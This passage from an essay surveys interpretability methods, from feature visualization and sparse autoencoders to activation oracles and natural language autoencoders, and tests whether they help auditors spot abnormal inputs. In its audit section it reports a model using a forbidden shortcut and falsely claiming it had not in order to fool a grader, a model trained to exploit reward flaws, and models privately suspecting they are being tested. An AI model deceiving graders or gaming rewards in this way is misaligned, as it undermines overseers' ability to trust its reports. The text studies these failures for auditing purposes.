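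*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much these pictures help. Ten people saw images that excited a unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with natural ones, and about 50% without any example images. The first two scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 and 2.0, by the formula used earlier for choosing between two clips. In a second experiment, people who knew this kind of network well did no better than people who didn't.

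The natural images may have had an advantage because the two new pictures were also photographs. But reviewers also mostly judge natural inputs, so the comparison is still relevant.

These scores come from the easiest version of the test, in which one of the two photographs activated the unit about as strongly as any photograph could and the other about as weakly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same test on nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. People scored about 80% with natural images on all nine. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers, and some had trained on 400 million images, but none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest.

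The researchers then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic images they fell nearly to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost any other, so people had learned little beyond what the unit does at its extreme. Most inputs a reviewer sees will be far from that extreme.

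### Why extreme examples can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes synthetic images made to excite a particular unit in the same way as photographs. They used units in the last layer, where each unit is known to stand for one category. If a synthetic image for the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should also excite the earlier units that respond to photographs of cats. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored roughly 0, so they mostly excited the last-layer units through different earlier units than photographs do.

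Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows which image produces each extreme. Guessing 0.5 for any other image gives an error of at most 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there could be another with the same two extreme images but such different activations on other images that no single method can predict both accurately.

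This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but guesses can still be useful, and Borowski's participants guessed well. However, the result fits the sharp fall in scores when the photographs became less extreme.

Real examples can be just as misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports which sentences most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, one was about a character taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who used only one collection would have had a convincing but incomplete account of the neuron.

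Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. They had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a unit most strongly, 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of units), and 14% of the sets picked at random.

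This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection also covers only a small part of the language, so the furthest sentences in different collections come from different groups of similar sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that pattern for anything.

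### Features with written descriptions

A network may spread one concept over many units and use one unit for several concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate the concepts again. As *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, an SAE converts a dense list of activations into a sparse one, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. In simplified form, it approximates the activations x as

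x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

Here each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for this input. Researchers hope that each feature matches a single concept.

The concept a feature represents still has to be identified, and a language model now usually does this. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a program sorts documents by how strongly they activate a feature, cuts out a snippet around the word that activates it most, and highlights the words that activate it. A language model reads the snippets and writes a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, the model uses it to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature.

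People can use the better descriptions too. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each read a description of each of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts excited it. With descriptions from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50 (87%). In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts predicted whether 30 passages would excite particular features. Their averaged answers were right for 27. The other three passages excited a feature when the experts had predicted they wouldn't.

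The medical features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so a typical feature would probably score below 90%. Both tests used equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Neither test measured whether a description helps someone notice an odd input, which is harder because the reviewer doesn't know which feature matters.

Some newer tests don't use human participants. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives the two-image test to GPT-5.6-Terra, with 5,000 pairs of images for each network and dataset. Testing people on that many pairs would be very expensive. But this version measures what a model can predict from a picture or description, and a person might not be able to make the same predictions.

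### Models that put activations into words

Other tools describe activations in sentences instead of listing features. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training one on questions with known answers, such as what tone a system prompt told an assistant to use. When *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated this training on another model, the oracle scored between 84% and 92.5% on three types of classification it wasn't trained on, where guessing would score 50%.

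An oracle's answer doesn't indicate how reliable it is. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that asking an oracle to state its confidence gave no useful signal on any of the four oracles they tested. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots in oracles after further training.

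A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns the activations h at a single token into a few short paragraphs. A second model sees only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activations as h′. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of

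‖h − h′‖²

The NLAs in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Some of the resulting descriptions capture information the model uses. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They converted both versions back to activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead.

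But the training rewards only reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a sentence can contain everything needed to recover the activations and still describe them incorrectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that didn't.

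Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the problem on one publicly released NLA. The NLA's second model, which reconstructs the activations, was used in place of a human reader. It matched the right description to the activations in all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it preferred the true version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is about one and a half standard errors above chance, so it could be luck.

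This stand-in had an advantage over any person because it could compare each description with the real activations. The false claims were also about the conversation itself, so a person could check them by reading it. Nobody can check claims about the model's intentions that way, and those are the claims auditors most want to rely on.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could assess only claims it could verify from the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's reasoning.

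### Do the descriptions predict behaviour?

A description that explains why a model did something should help a reader predict what the model would do under slightly different conditions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that no one had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function that produces random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

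The researchers collected 1,294 proposed edits of this kind, about half of which changed the model's behaviour. An AI model then read the original transcript and estimated the chance that each edit would matter. In some runs it could also use one of the three tools. The scores are AUROCs, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
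| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA descriptions | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. An NLA description stated the cause outright for 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

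NLA descriptions could also be misleading. Gemma once looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't asked for, copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predicting model wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter. Without the descriptions, the predicting model had leaned towards the right answer.

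The readers in this test were AI models, and people might use the tools differently. I doubt people would do much better, since the descriptions usually didn't contain the information the models were missing.

Activations can still reveal things that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and a writer's native language. For nearly every wording of the questions, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either input. An auditor with access to a stronger model may therefore learn more by giving that model the input, though this isn't possible when the model being audited is the strongest one.

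### What activation-based audits have found

Audits of new models have produced the best evidence that these descriptions are useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions referred to the language of the answer long before the model began writing it, in one case before the user mentioned vodka. This made them suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

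Descriptions of activations have also led people to suspect deception. Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro, a type of shortcut its instructions forbade, and added a line to its program saying it had used none. The transcript contained no explanation. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

People can also use activations to look for a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if the description of the activations at any of those tokens referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, two counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test questions more realistic lowered the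 rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it. The measure therefore seems to track suspicion, although a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks a test is 20% likely.

In a more controlled trial, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its reward system, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. With an NLA, the auditor could find the cause of these odd habits without access to the training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help. The NLA didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the habits, but it helped explain those the auditor had already noticed.

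As is typical of these successes, someone had already seen strange behaviour or chosen something specific to look for, and the descriptions suggested an explanation that other evidence could then test. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in four published case studies of this kind, including the replies in Russian, Claude Opus could have guessed the cause from an account of the behaviour alone. This makes the descriptions seem less essential, but a correct lead is still useful when the alternative is to search a huge collection of training data.

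### Does a normal-looking activation mean a normal input?

A reviewer who finds nothing odd in the activations can't conclude that the input was normal. An abnormal input may produce the same activations as a normal one, the reviewer may look at the wrong layer or token, or the translation of the activations may leave out the difference.

Metamers show that very different inputs can have nearly the same activations at a given layer. Even when the activations differ, what descriptions of them reveal depends on the layer and the part of the text they come from. In the trial with Haiku 3.5, descriptions of activations from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the flaws in the reward system, but descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that researchers had trained to keep a word secret, and the word appeared far more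 often in descriptions from the start of the model's reply than in those from anywhere else.

NLA descriptions can wrongly suggest that a model has no suspicions, as one of Anthropic's own evaluations shows. The evaluation places Opus 4.6 in a situation where it could blackmail an engineer, and the model sometimes writes that the situation looks like a test. The NLA descriptions revealed this suspicion in fewer responses than the model's own text did. The 50 sampled tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion showed no sign of it. Describing every token would help only partly, and it is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens because each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

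Planted anomalies can also make the tools look more sensitive than they are. Karvonen and colleagues note that a secret word or a trained-in quirk often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for things that don't belong. When the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", nothing in the description looks out of place.

If a reviewer of the descriptions catches few abnormal inputs, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an input is normal, just as it is for transcripts that an auditor has cleared. For example, if 1% of inputs are abnormal and the reviewer flags 10% of those and 4% of the normal ones, an unflagged input still has about a 0.9% chance of being abnormal, barely below the original 1%.
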